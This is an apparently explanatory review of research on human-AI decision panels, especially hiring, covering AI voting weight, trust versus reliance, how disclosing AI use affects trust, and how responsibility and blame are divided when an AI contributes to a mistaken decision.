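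AIs can share mistakes just as colleagues can. When three independent AIs that are each right 70% of the time all agree on a yes-or-no question, they are right 93% of the time, compared with 70% for three copies of one AI. An employer that buys three hiring tools may find that they all run on the same model, in which case the panel should give their agreement much less weight than it probably will.

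### When the AI has an equal vote

A team can try to protect the AI's influence by giving it a vote. *Competent but Rigid* (2023) tested letting an AI discuss and vote on equal terms with its human teammates. According to Chiang and colleagues, people still treated the AI as secondary because it could take only a limited part in the group's dynamics.

An AI with an equal vote can still have less influence than the people it votes with. If a panel of three people and an AI discusses a candidate before voting, each person can influence the other three votes as well as casting their own, while an AI that nobody listens to has only its own vote. The chatbots of 2026 converse far better than earlier systems, so this gap may have narrowed.

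Adding a second AI changes how voting power is divided, even if nobody listens to either AI. If two AIs and three people have one vote each and the AIs always vote alike, the AIs together hold half the total voting power, the same as a single AI with a weight of 40%. If the AIs often disagree, they don't act as a bloc. A team that gives votes to several AIs should therefore check how often they vote together before deciding that the people have a safe majority.

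### Which procedures change the AI's influence

The strongest evidence from a real group discussion is that access to facts helps. Teams hiring a pilot more than doubled their rate of correct decisions when the AI had everyone's information, and they stopped relying on their first preferences. An effect that large is unlikely to be due to chance, though a complete fact sheet might have worked as well as a chatbot.

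Most of the evidence on using several AIs concerns whether they agree. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, people adopted a correct majority answer in the income task about half as often when one AI dissented, while adding two AIs changed accuracy by a few points at most. However, the researchers did not assign whether the AIs agreed, and unanimous cases may also have been easier. The quiz results point in the same direction and have the same limitation.

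Private judgement and speaking order have much less evidence behind them than their reputation suggests. Natali et al. (2026) distinguish "group-first" from "AI-first" deliberation by whether people confer before or after the AI answers. The quiz teams always conferred first. In the devil's advocate experiment, everyone made a private prediction and then saw the AI's before any discussion, while the groups in the 2023 experiment saw the AI's prediction straight away. None of these experiments tried both orders with the same kind of people and the same AI. The quiz teams were also experts with better AIs, so their low over-reliance doesn't show that their procedure worked.

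Voting worked better than advice in *Beyond AI advice*, which supports private judgement, but the people in that study never talked to each other. The main reason to score candidates privately first is therefore that independent errors tend to cancel out when scores are combined. A company with enough vacancies could test the order by showing the panel the AI's scores before the discussion for a random half of its candidates and after it for the rest, then comparing how close the panel's final scores are to the AI's.

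## Trust in the AI and trust among colleagues

Surveys find that teams that trust their AI more also give its judgement more weight, but there is little evidence that either causes the other. More experiments have looked at how an AI on the team affects people's trust in one another.

### Trust, reliance and weight

Research on trust at work often starts from a 1995 definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which Georganta and Ulfert (2024) quote in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*. Trust is the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party" in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the first, even if the first cannot monitor or control the other. Vulnerability is the key part. A department head who can veto any hire risks little by letting the AI's score count, so she doesn't need to trust it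 as much as she would without a veto.

Lee and See adapted the idea to automated systems in 2004. *Trust and AI weight* (Wen, Wang and Chen, 2025) summarises Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent can help someone reach a goal when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Both definitions describe a state of mind, whereas reliance is what a person does with the AI's advice.

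The AI's weight in a decision doesn't show how much a panel member trusts it if that person didn't choose the weight. Suppose the HR manager thinks the AI's scores are worthless but signs an offer letter because company policy obliges the panel to hire anyone whose total reaches 65. She relies on the AI without trusting it, a combination that Raees and Papangelis also describe. Her future colleague on the panel worked with a similar system in an earlier job and would gladly give it half the decision, but head office has fixed its weight at 10%.

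Researchers do not always distinguish trust from reliance. Raees and Papangelis note that some call people's ratings of a system "perceived trust" and their use of it "demonstrated trust", which makes reliance sound like a kind of trust. In their summary for the Journal of Management Studies, the researchers who ran the six credit-rating studies write that trust in the AI stayed "guarded" because people rarely stopped anchoring on their own first impressions. But people can stay near a first estimate for reasons unrelated to trust.

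Mayer and colleagues divided trustworthiness, a judgement about the other party, into ability, integrity and benevolence (concern for one's interests). Trust itself has a cognitive side, confidence that someone is capable and reliable, and an affective side, based on emotional ties and a belief in their good intentions. A panel member might have strong cognitive trust in a scoring system but no affective trust in it.

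### Whether trust sets the weight

Wen and colleagues studied this question directly by surveying students on Master of Business Administration (MBA) courses at a business college in southern China, 111 about recruitment and 210 about performance reviews. They call the students managers in the paper's abstract, but 44% of the recruitment group and 39.5% of the performance review group were ordinary employees.

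The students read that their company had introduced an AI agent as a colleague, and that a weighted average of their scores and the AI's would determine the final decision. They answered three questions about their trust in AI and three about their willingness to collaborate with it, all on a six-point scale. Then they set the AI's weight with a slider from 0 to 100%.

| | Recruitment | Performance reviews |
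|---|---|---|
| Average weight given to the AI | 41.7% | 48.6% |
| Standard deviation of the weights | 16.0 points | 20.8 points |
| Correlation of trust with weight | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Correlation of willingness with weight | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Correlation of trust with willingness | 0.68 | 0.69 |

With correlations of this size, differences in trust account for about 30% of the variance in the weights. Given the spread of the answers, people who scored one point higher on the trust scale gave the AI, on average, about 11 points more weight in the recruitment survey and 13 points more in the other. This is a substantial difference, but people who trusted AI equally still disagreed a lot about how much weight to give it.

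Wen and colleagues explain the link with Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, in which trust begins as an attitude, becomes a decision to rely on someone, and ends in an act of delegation. In the surveys, the trust rating represents the attitude, willingness to collaborate represents the decision, and the slider represents the act.

In the recruitment survey, people who were one standard deviation higher on trust were 0.61 standard deviations higher on willingness. Among people with equal trust, those who were one standard deviation higher on willingness gave the AI 0.35 standard deviations more weight. The indirect link between trust and weight through willingness is the product of these two figures, 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.40). Trust also had a direct link to weight of 0.35, so willingness accounts for a little over a third of the total link between trust and weight.

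The second survey added five statements about free will, such as "AI has free will" and "AI has the ability to make decisions". The link between trust and willingness to work with AI was weaker among people who agreed with these statements. Each extra point of trust added 4.8 points of weight through willingness among people who saw little free will in AI, and 3.3 points among those who saw a lot. Wen and colleagues suggest that people find an AI with a will of its own threatening, so even those who trust it hesitate to work with it.

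### Problems with the trust surveys

The surveys cannot show that trust comes first, because each student answered all the questions in one sitting and the researchers did nothing to raise or lower anyone's trust. The answers also support the opposite order, in which people who plan to work with AI come to trust it and then give it weight.

The correlations in the table allow a rough comparison of the two orders. In the recruitment survey, they imply a path of 0.26 from trust through willingness and 0.20 from willingness through trust. In the performance survey, the figures are 0.22 and 0.24, so the reversed order is slightly stronger. These calculations leave out the adjustments in the published models, but they show that the data can do little to distinguish the two orders.

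The trust scale also overlaps with what it is supposed to explain. Two of its three questions, how likely people are to accept decision-making advice from AI and how secure they feel about following its decisions, are close to questions about reliance. Someone who says they would accept an AI's advice and then gives it a high weight has almost answered the same question twice, so the two answers would be correlated even if trust as an attitude had no effect.

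An example in the instructions may have inflated the average weights by drawing students towards 50%. Before setting the slider, everyone read about a manager and an AI who each had 50% of the weight in scoring two applicants. The students' averages of 41.7% and 48.6% are well above the 30% that managers accepted in the 2021 studies by Haesevoets and colleagues, although warmer attitudes to AI since then could also explain the difference.

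An example that raised everyone's answer equally would raise the averages but not change the correlation with trust. It therefore gives more reason to doubt that people want to give an AI 40% to 50% of the weight in a decision than to doubt that trust and weight are correlated. The question was also ambiguous, because it asked how much weight people would "expect" the AI to have, which could mean either a preference or a prediction.

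Familiarity with AI explains only a small part of the link between trust in AI and the weight people gave it. People who knew more about AI trusted it more and gave it more weight, but controlling for familiarity in the recruitment survey reduces the correlation between trust and weight only from 0.55 to about 0.48. Wen and colleagues also report that experience of working with AI correlated negatively with trust, probably because of how they coded the answers. Experience had an average of 1.73 in a group where 27% had worked with AI, which fits a code of 1 for yes and 2 for no. If so, people with experience trusted AI more.

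The free-will result is the hardest to reconcile with its explanation, that free will makes an AI threatening. People who perceived more free will in the AI tended to give it more weight, but one would expect them to give it less if free will were threatening. The correlation was 0.54, almost as high as the one between trust and weight. Perceived free will also correlated with trust (0.45) and willingness to collaborate (0.46).

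Strictly speaking, the two findings are compatible, because Wen and colleagues claim only that trust makes less difference to willingness among people who see free will in AI, not that these people are less willing. But the smaller effect may come from the survey's six-point scale rather than from fear. People who saw a lot of free will were already more willing to collaborate, so they had less room to move up. Agreeing that AI "has the ability to make decisions" may also just reflect a good opinion of it. A company should not conclude from this survey that teams would give its AI more weight if it seemed less independent.

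The evidence that experience changes reliance is firmer. In the colour-estimation experiment by Love and colleagues, people gave the AI's advice less weight once its recommendations got worse. The researchers controlled the AI's accuracy, so its decline clearly caused the change. It is less clear whether this happened through a loss of trust, since people might rely less on a poor adviser without any change in how vulnerable they are willing to be.

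To test whether trust affects weight, a researcher could show some panels an AI's successes and others its failures, measure trust with questions that don't mention following advice, and then let the panels set the weight. But the track record might affect the weight directly rather than through trust. A stronger design would also raise some panels' trust in the AI without giving them information about its accuracy, for example by making the AI friendlier.

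### Whether weight sets trust

Very few experiments vary an AI's share of a decision and measure how much people trust the AI or the team. The closest experiments usually measure something other than trust, and most vary the AI's role in broad steps rather than percentages.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, studied a question close to this topic: how fair people find a procedure when the government delegates decisions to a machine. Their vignettes covered predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement, and varied the degree of delegation in four steps. Gescher (2023), in the master's thesis *The Human Touch in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Decision-Making*, also studied fairness, asking how fair 797 employees found decisions that people and AI made together. One vignette study of legal decisions includes trust ratings, though it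 is mainly about responsibility.

Fairness ratings are a poor measure of trust. An applicant may think it fair that an AI scores everyone by the same rule but doubt that it can recognise a good accountant, or she may trust its accuracy but think it unfair that no person read her application.

Without good experiments, it is hard to predict even the direction of the effect. A higher weight could lower trust by leaving people with less control and by making the AI's mistakes more visible. If the AI has 10% of the score, its errors change few decisions and the panel may never notice them, but at 60% the same errors lead to bad hires that people remember. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, so the same AI could lose more trust at a higher weight. A high weight could also raise trust, because it gives people more chances to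 see a good AI perform well, and employees may take it as a sign that management has checked the system.

An experiment on this would have to separate the effect of the weight from the effect of the outcome. The divisive candidate is rejected when the AI has 10% of the score but hired when it has 30%. If she trusts the panel more in the second case, the reason may just be that she got the job. A candidate with 80 from the AI and an average of 80 from the people is hired at any weight, so comparing such candidates across weights would show how the weight itself affects trust.

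Researchers would also need separate answers from panel members, other employees and applicants. Panel members see the AI's scores and can compare them with their own. Other employees may know only the rule, and applicants may learn only the result.

### Trust in a team with an AI member

More researchers have compared teams that include an AI with all-human teams. These experiments vary who is on the team rather than how much each member's judgement counts, but they do measure trust between human teammates.

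*Would you trust an AI team member?* (Georganta and Ulfert, 2024) provides the largest set, with 247 teams of two and 106 teams of three. The participants were mostly students at a German university, with some from a Dutch one in the three-member teams. Each team planned a fitness app for students and for people over 65 by choosing among options in a text chat. Members had different roles and facts, and the team needed everyone's facts to make the right choices.

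In some teams, another participant played a software developer who was supposedly an AI. The researchers gave every software developer, human or "AI", the same training in writing short, factual messages like a chatbot's. This removed most differences in style and ability, so the comparison shows the effect of believing that a teammate is an AI, not how people respond to the strengths and mistakes of a real one.

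The table gives the other members' average trust in the software developer on a five-point scale.

| Team size | Kind of trust | "AI" developer | Human developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Cognitive | 3.95 | 4.25 |
| Two | Affective | 3.40 | 3.51 |
| Three | Cognitive | 3.93 | 3.95 |
| Three | Affective | 3.21 | 3.44 |

Only the difference in cognitive trust in the two-member teams was statistically significant, at about a third of a standard deviation. People in these pairs also identified less with their team if they thought their partner was an AI (an average of 4.66 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.23). Their teams performed about equally well.

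The participants who played the AI also trusted their partners less, with an average of 3.57 compared with 3.85 for developers who played a human. Both groups knew their partners were human. Perhaps their partners wrote more coldly to a supposed machine, or perhaps playing one made the participants feel like outsiders. Either way, the label affected both sides of the relationship, so people's opinions of AI may not fully explain the lower trust.

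In the three-member teams, Georganta and Ulfert found no significant difference in trust in the developer or in the team as a whole. The gap in cognitive trust almost disappeared, but the gap in affective trust was 0.23 points, about a third of a standard deviation and similar to the significant gap in the pairs. With only 106 teams, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

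Georganta and Ulfert raise the possibility that a second human colleague makes it easier to accept an AI, which would be encouraging for a panel of three people and an AI. But they ran the two team sizes as separate studies and did not randomly assign people to them. *Unveiling Team Emergent States in the Age of Human-AI Teaming* also found negative effects in teams of three. In its experiment, 67 pairs completed a task and then gained a third member, either a person or an AI. Pairs that gained an AI felt less cohesive and identified less with their team, though they felt no less safe speaking up.

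That experiment added the newcomer to an existing pair, whereas Georganta and Ulfert's teams had all their members from the start. A new AI may be more disruptive when people already have a way of working together. A hiring panel that has met every month for years is more like the existing pairs.

The kind of trust affected also varies. In the scenario study in *My colleague is an AI!*, Georganta and Ulfert asked 127 people to imagine working for a publisher whose data analyst had moved to another project. The replacement was either an AI or a person with much the same profile. People rated the AI as less trustworthy and had less affective trust in it, but their cognitive trust and their choices about how to work with the newcomer did not differ. In the real two-member teams, there was a gap in cognitive trust but no significant gap in affective trust.

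This may be because the scenario described the newcomer as competent and gave participants no chance to test that by working with it. The app teams worked together for up to 40 minutes, and people may have expected more of an AI than a student playing the role could provide. Whatever the reason, the idea that people trust an AI cognitively but not emotionally fits the results of the scenario study much better than those of the app teams.

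Some comparisons find no difference in trust between human and AI teammates. *Feedback from AI Team Members* describes a scenario study in which 511 people received feedback on their own trustworthiness from a teammate. Inaccurate feedback made people see themselves as less trustworthy, but they trusted the teammate equally whether it was a person or an AI.

### How a colleague's opinion of the AI spreads

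Panel members rarely form their opinions of an AI independently. Suppose the department head remarks that the last two candidates the AI recommended were poor hires. The future colleague respects her judgement and starts to doubt the AI. The HR manager thinks the department head is still annoyed about losing an argument over one of those hires, and ignores the remark.

*You, Me, and the AI* (Erengin et al., 2025) reports two studies in which a colleague's trust in the AI strongly predicted the participant's own. The link disappeared when the participant considered the colleague less trustworthy. One study was an online experiment with people who had work experience, and the other observed how people behaved towards an AI with a physical body when money was at stake.

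The second result, that agreement depended on trust in the colleague, suggests that people were taking the colleague's opinion into account. Two people who watch the same AI may reach the same opinion without influencing each other, especially in an observational study, but then they should agree about equally often whether or not they trust each other.

Three panel members may therefore all distrust the AI for reasons that came from only one of them. If the panel then meets to set the AI's weight, its most respected member could largely decide the figure without asking for special authority. Members could each rate the AI and suggest a weight privately before anyone speaks, as they might when scoring candidates.

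The finding also complicates the surveys of trust and weight, because Wen and colleagues questioned people individually about an imagined AI, with no colleague to praise or criticise it. In a real team, the AI's weight may depend less on each person's trust than on whose trust the others follow. For *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 people who had worked in teams of three with an AI, asking how they saw and reacted to the spread of trust and distrust. Interviews can reveal what people noticed but are less suited to measuring influence they did not notice.

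### A better player and a less trusting team

Adding an AI can reduce trust even when the AI is very good at the task. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) tested this with a video game in which players have a minute to collect ingredients for a recipe. Two teams of two, playing side by side, formed a "firm". After six rounds, the researchers replaced one member of some teams with the game's own AI player, and everyone played six more.

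In individual play, the AI collected 7.5 ingredients per round, compared with 6.4 for the average person, and only 3% of people outperformed it. But teams that received an AI collected 8% fewer ingredients in the next round than teams that kept their original members, Kogut told Harvard Business Review in 2024. The gap then halved and disappeared in the final round. People on teams with an AI bumped into each other more and coordinated less well, according to Columbia Business School.

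Dell'Acqua and colleagues also found that automation reduced team trust and individual effort. The bonus went to the whole team, so people had a financial reason to welcome a strong player, but 84% preferred their human teammates. Columbia's account adds that people reported more suspicion of the AI after playing with it. Practice with the AI therefore seems to have improved their play more than their trust, although six one-minute rounds gave them little time to get used to it.

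Replacing any teammate is disruptive, so a comparison with unchanged teams exaggerates the effect of AI itself. According to an earlier summary of *Super Mario Meets AI*, the researchers tried to account for this by also assigning new human players to some teams. Kogut said adding an AI was distinctive because it also disrupted the all-human team playing alongside. In the first round after the change, that neighbouring team contributed as much to the firm's decline as the team with the AI did.

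The harm was greatest in teams with low or medium skill. The most skilled teams collected slightly more ingredients after gaining an AI. Kogut advises managers to introduce AI first among their best workers.

The game differs greatly from a hiring panel. Its AI could not explain its moves, listen to a teammate or agree on a plan, all of which a chatbot of late 2026 can do. The AI also replaced one of the players' partners, whereas a panel usually adds an AI without removing anyone. The experiment is still a useful warning that an AI's accuracy does not guarantee the trust or effort of the people around it. A panel could give its AI the weight that makes its decisions most accurate and still lose some of the benefit if members prepare less carefully for interviews.

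### Trust in people who use AI

People who admit to using AI can lose others' trust. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments on this effect with more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

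Trust still fell when people described their AI use more mildly, saying that they had used it only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output. These results suggest that even a small role for AI can reduce trust in the person who uses it. They do not show whether a larger role reduces trust more, which would require comparing several clearly described levels of AI involvement.

The participants in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) included students, hiring managers and legal analysts. Those with a positive view of technology still lost trust, but slightly less. Schilke and Reimann argue that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work done with AI seems less legitimate to them.

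They develop this explanation in a 2026 paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, with an example much like the hiring panel. An HR manager tells her team that she used ChatGPT to evaluate and shortlist candidates. Her colleagues may think that this is not how people normally hire, that she is avoiding work, or that the shortlist does not reflect her own judgement. These concerns are about what Schilke and Reimann call typicality, commitment and authenticity. In a vignette experiment and a replication, disclosure lowered perceptions of all three in sequence, and then trust.

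The effect of disclosure on trust is well supported, because the researchers decided who read about it. The order of the steps between disclosure and trust is less certain. The researchers did not assign participants' views of typicality, commitment and authenticity, so the analysis has some of the same difficulty as the path from trust to weight through willingness. People might first feel less trust and then find reasons for it.

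Hiding AI use is risky because trust falls furthest when somebody else exposes it. Suppose, with invented figures, that disclosure would lower trust in the HR manager by 15 points and exposure would lower it by 30. Looking only at trust, she would lose less on average by keeping quiet only if the chance of exposure were below 50%. A company that wants honesty therefore has to make discovery likely or reduce the loss of trust from disclosure. Schilke and Reimann suggest that this loss may be smaller where colleagues regard AI use as normal. Openly agreeing on the AI's weight might help in this way, because using the AI would then be the panel's rule rather than one member's shortcut.

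The amount of detail in a notice about AI use can also affect trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles with a one-line notice, a detailed notice or no notice. Only the detailed notice lowered readers' trust ratings and subscriptions, though about two thirds of readers said they preferred it. Both notices led readers to check sources more often, so the one-line notice changed behavior without lowering reported trust. In interviews, readers said they checked sources mainly because the topic interested them.

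## Who is held responsible for a joint decision

Suppose the hiring panel's AI misreads the dates on an applicant's CV and misses six years of her experience, so it scores her 30 instead of 80. The department head scores her 60, the HR manager 70 and the future colleague 80. With 30% of the weight on the AI, her total is 58 and the panel rejects her. With the correct AI score, her total would have been 73. A competitor hires her, she does very well there, and the mistake comes to light when she asks to see her file.

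The question of who was responsible can mean at least five things:

| Kind | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Contributing to the outcome | The AI's misreading lowered the total from 73 to 58 |
| Felt responsibility | Regarding the outcome as one's own doing | The HR manager had the CV and wishes she had checked the dates |
| Attributed responsibility | What other people assign to each party | The applicant blames the panel, and the panel blames the AI |
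| Accountability | Having to explain the decision and facing sanctions for it | The department head signed the rejection and must explain it to her boss |
| Legal liability | Having to pay compensation or a penalty under the law | The company may have to pay if the AI's errors amount to unlawful discrimination |

Responsibility, blame and accountability for a decision often fall on different parties. A department head can be accountable for a decision even if she feels no responsibility for it. An AI can help cause a bad decision, and people can blame it, but nobody can cut its pay or sue it. Wiles and colleagues call this mismatch an "accountability wedge". A manager they interviewed put the fault for an AI's mistake "on the technology", but admitted that "it's not like we're going to penalize the AI".

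Others besides the four who scored the applicant share causal responsibility for her rejection. Whoever set the AI's weight at 30% contributed, because at 10% she would have had 66 points and got the job. The company that built the AI also contributed.

### Measuring causal responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to put a number on causal responsibility. In a vote, a member's degree of responsibility for the result is

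1 / (1 + *k*)

where *k* is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before this member's vote decided the result. Members whose votes did not contribute get 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six supporters could have reversed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change first, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

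Suppose the hiring panel votes instead of averaging, again with weights of 40 for the AI and 20 for each person, and a majority of the weight is needed to hire. If all four vote to reject the candidate, none of them could have reversed the result alone. If one person had voted to hire, the AI's vote would have decided the result, because 20 and 40 make 60. The AI's degree of causal responsibility is therefore 1/2. Each person's degree is also 1/2, despite having half the AI's weight, because that person's vote would have been decisive if the AI had voted to hire.

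| Who votes to reject | AI's degree | Degree of each person voting to reject |
|---|---|---|
| The AI and all three people | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The AI and two people | 1 | 1/2 |
| The AI and one person | 1 | 1 |
| All three people, but not the AI | 0 | 1 |

The AI's extra weight makes a difference only in the second row, where the AI could have reversed the rejection by itself but neither person could. The degrees of responsibility add up to 2 in the first row and 3 in the last. Because the total is not fixed, giving the AI more responsibility does not necessarily leave the people with less.

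Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, admits that the definition is naive and discusses several alternatives. One uses the total weight of the votes that must change instead of their number. If a person's vote counts as 1 and the AI's as 2, the AI's degree of responsibility for a unanimous rejection stays at 1/2 and each person's falls to 1/3. But these figures depend on the units, and with weights of 20 and 40 the AI's degree is 1/21 and each person's is 1/41.

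Another alternative counts the different changes to the other votes that would make a member's vote decisive. After a unanimous rejection, the other three votes could have differed in seven ways. Six of these would have made the AI's vote decisive, and only two would have made any one person's decisive. This three-to-one ratio is the same as in the Banzhaf index of voting power.

Responsibility is harder to assign when scores are averaged, because a score can change by any amount. In the opening example, the applicant would have got the job if the AI had scored her correctly, if the department head had given her a 90, or if the HR manager had given her a 100. On the simplest reading, all three therefore have a degree of responsibility of 1. Even the future colleague, who gave her an 80, has a degree of 1/2, because a higher score could have mattered if someone else's had also been different.

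Halpern's refined definition avoids this by allowing only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened. Reading the dates correctly is more normal than misreading them, while a score of 100 for a 70-point applicant is less normal, so the AI's error counts as the cause. What is normal can depend on how often something happens, moral rules or agreed conventions, and people can disagree about all of these.

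### From cause to blame

Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what she believed before acting. Suppose the HR manager votes to reject an applicant, expects the others to do the same, and sees a 10% chance that the applicant is suitable. Her degree of blame for rejecting a suitable applicant is 10% of her degree of responsibility, which is 1/2, or 0.05. If the AI's maker had warned customers that the system often misreads CVs like this one, perhaps she should have put the chance at 40%, which would raise her degree of blame to 0.2. Courts also have to choose whether to judge people by what they believed or by what they should have known. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its side effects has no blame by the first standard but a good deal by the second.

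The definitions deliberately leave out intentions and the other options a person had, so they don't settle who is morally responsible. Halpern also applies the measure to a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have started on its own. Each gets a degree of 1/2, even though lightning can't be morally responsible. An AI's degree of 1/2 likewise means that its vote contributed, and leaves open whether it makes sense to hold an AI to account.

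People may judge responsibility in a similar way. Halpern cites experiments in which people seemed to consider how many changes would have made someone's action decisive. Later experiments he cites suggest that they also consider how many ways there were to make it decisive. If so, people may blame panel members less for a unanimous mistake than for one made by a close vote, even though more of the members were wrong.

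### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be blamed for an AI's mistakes. Traditionally, a machine's maker or operator is held responsible for what it does. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that this is fair only if they can predict the machine's behaviour, which they cannot do, even in principle, if it learns. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* connects this argument to control, on the grounds that the less people can intervene in what a technology does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

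The weakest step in the argument is concluding that the company is blameless because its AI behaves unpredictably. The company cannot know which CV its AI will misread, but it can find out by testing that the AI misreads some. If it skips the tests, or sees the results and adds no checks, people can blame it for that choice. Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame likewise requires only a known chance of harm. The argument is stronger when nobody could reasonably have foreseen even the type of error.

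Accountability can also exist without blame. A company can decide in advance who must explain the AI's mistakes, and the law can make the company pay for them, just as employers sometimes pay for staff mistakes that no manager could have predicted. This helps an applicant who wants compensation and an explanation, but it does less for one who wants to know who did wrong, because perhaps nobody did.

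Another difference from Matthias's case is that the panel's three members also judged the applicant and could have caught the error. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) mentions a competing idea called "responsibility abundance", where the problem is that too many parties could be responsible. The panel, the AI's maker and whoever set the weight can all blame each other.

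The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the human closest to an automated system's failure takes the blame despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, while the human in a moral crumple zone absorbs blame that would otherwise fall on the system and the company behind it. Suppose the HR manager, whose name is on every rejection, has an afternoon to approve the AI's decisions on 400 applications. She would have well under a minute for each.

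However, the person closest to a failure is sometimes the right one to blame. If the HR manager had an hour with the misread CV and the authority to correct the score, "the AI got it wrong" is a poor excuse. Making somebody answerable also has a practical benefit, because people who expect others to evaluate their judgement tend to check more carefully. But this only helps if they have the time to check and the power to act on what they find.

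Both problems can occur in the same decision, with the AI's maker blamed too little and the panel too much. How people assign responsibility in practice partly determines which problem is more common.

### An AI partner instead of a colleague

Nyilasy and colleagues tested whether people hold a worker more responsible when the worker's partner is an AI. Across four studies, 1,801 people read about a two-member team that handled bank loans. An internal investigation had found the team responsible for an error, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. Participants did not learn which member had caused it. Half read that the worker's partner was an AI, and half that it was a colleague. All participants then divided responsibility on sliders from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more responsibility for the worker.

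| Study | Worker | Partner is an AI | Partner is a person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2, serious harm | Somebody else | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2, minor harm | Somebody else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 | Somebody else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

The paper gives two values for serious harm with an AI partner, 65.59 in its overview table and 64.59 in the text. The lower one is almost certainly correct. The paper's standardised differences, 0.71 for serious harm and 0.60 for minor harm, should both be the raw difference divided by the same standard deviation. A raw difference of 13.2 points for serious harm fits this, but the overview table's 14.2 does not. The effect therefore ranged from 7 to about 13 points.

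In Study 1, people took less than half of the responsibility on average, whether their partner was an AI or a human. Those with an AI partner placed themselves close to the middle of the scale, while those with a human partner shifted some of the responsibility onto the colleague. The AI seems to have made people less inclined to excuse themselves, but they still didn't accept most of the blame. In Studies 3 and 4, which used three questions instead of one, people with an AI partner did take more than half. In Study 4, people imagining themselves with an AI took about as much responsibility (55.6) as onlookers assigned to a worker with a human partner (55.1), so the AI's effect roughly cancelled out people's tendency to go easy on themselves.

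Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. People see an AI as working within limits set by others, so the human seems to be the one who was free to question or overrule the result. In Study 2, participants rated the worker's share of the pair's autonomy at about 71 out of 100 with an AI partner and 53 with a human one. In a statistical model, this difference accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point average rise in responsibility.

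The model has the same weakness as the surveys of trust and weight. The researchers did not vary autonomy, and participants rated it after they had assigned responsibility. Someone who had just blamed the worker may then have decided that the worker was free to act. The studies give some reason to doubt two other explanations. People with an AI partner did not report a greater threat to their self-worth, and although they saw less of a mind in the AI, this did not predict how they divided responsibility.

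In Study 2, answers about serious harm also varied more with an AI partner (a standard deviation of 22.7 points) than with a human one (10.8 points). Perhaps most people split responsibility about evenly between two human colleagues, while some refused to hold an AI responsible at all and others treated it much like a colleague.

Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies; that is, they did not publicly commit to their predictions and analyses before collecting the data. Researchers who can choose their analyses afterwards are more likely to find effects that are not real. That risk is limited here because the effect appeared in all four studies, usually by a wide margin, and the data are public. The result of Study 1 is the least certain, with a *p*-value of 0.036. If there were no real effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The more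 serious limitation is that every study involved an imagined error by a pair at a bank.

Judgements of machines acting alone are less consistent. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (Gall and Stanton, 2024) cites one study in which people held a self-driving car less responsible for a crash than a human driver, and another in which they blamed the automation more.

### A bigger role for the AI

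In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) kept the same two parties, an AI and a human reviewer, but changed what each did. The 300 participants, adults aged 18 to 35 who were not legal experts, each read about a completed sentencing recommendation that had given too little weight to mitigating facts. In the low-involvement scenario, the AI only searched and organised documents, and the reviewer judged the evidence. In the moderate-involvement scenario, the AI made a recommendation, which the reviewer could check against the evidence, revise or reject. In the high-involvement scenario, the AI did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result.

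| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's responsibility | 5.56 | 4.44 | 3.87 |
| AI's responsibility | 1.99 | 3.22 | 4.76 |
| Reviewer's control | 5.07 | 3.94 | 3.32 |
| Trust in the AI | 3.15 | 3.52 | 3.73 |

In the high scenario, people held the AI more responsible than the human reviewer who confirmed its recommendation. About two thirds of the fall in the reviewer's responsibility occurred between the low and moderate scenarios, even though the reviewer in the moderate scenario could still reject anything the AI proposed. A formal right to reject proposals may therefore do less than designers and companies expect to keep responsibility with people and protect the AI from blame.

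The reviewer's rating fell by 1.69 points and the AI's rose by 2.77, so the total went up. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility can also add up to different totals, but a single slider between two parties cannot show a change in the total.

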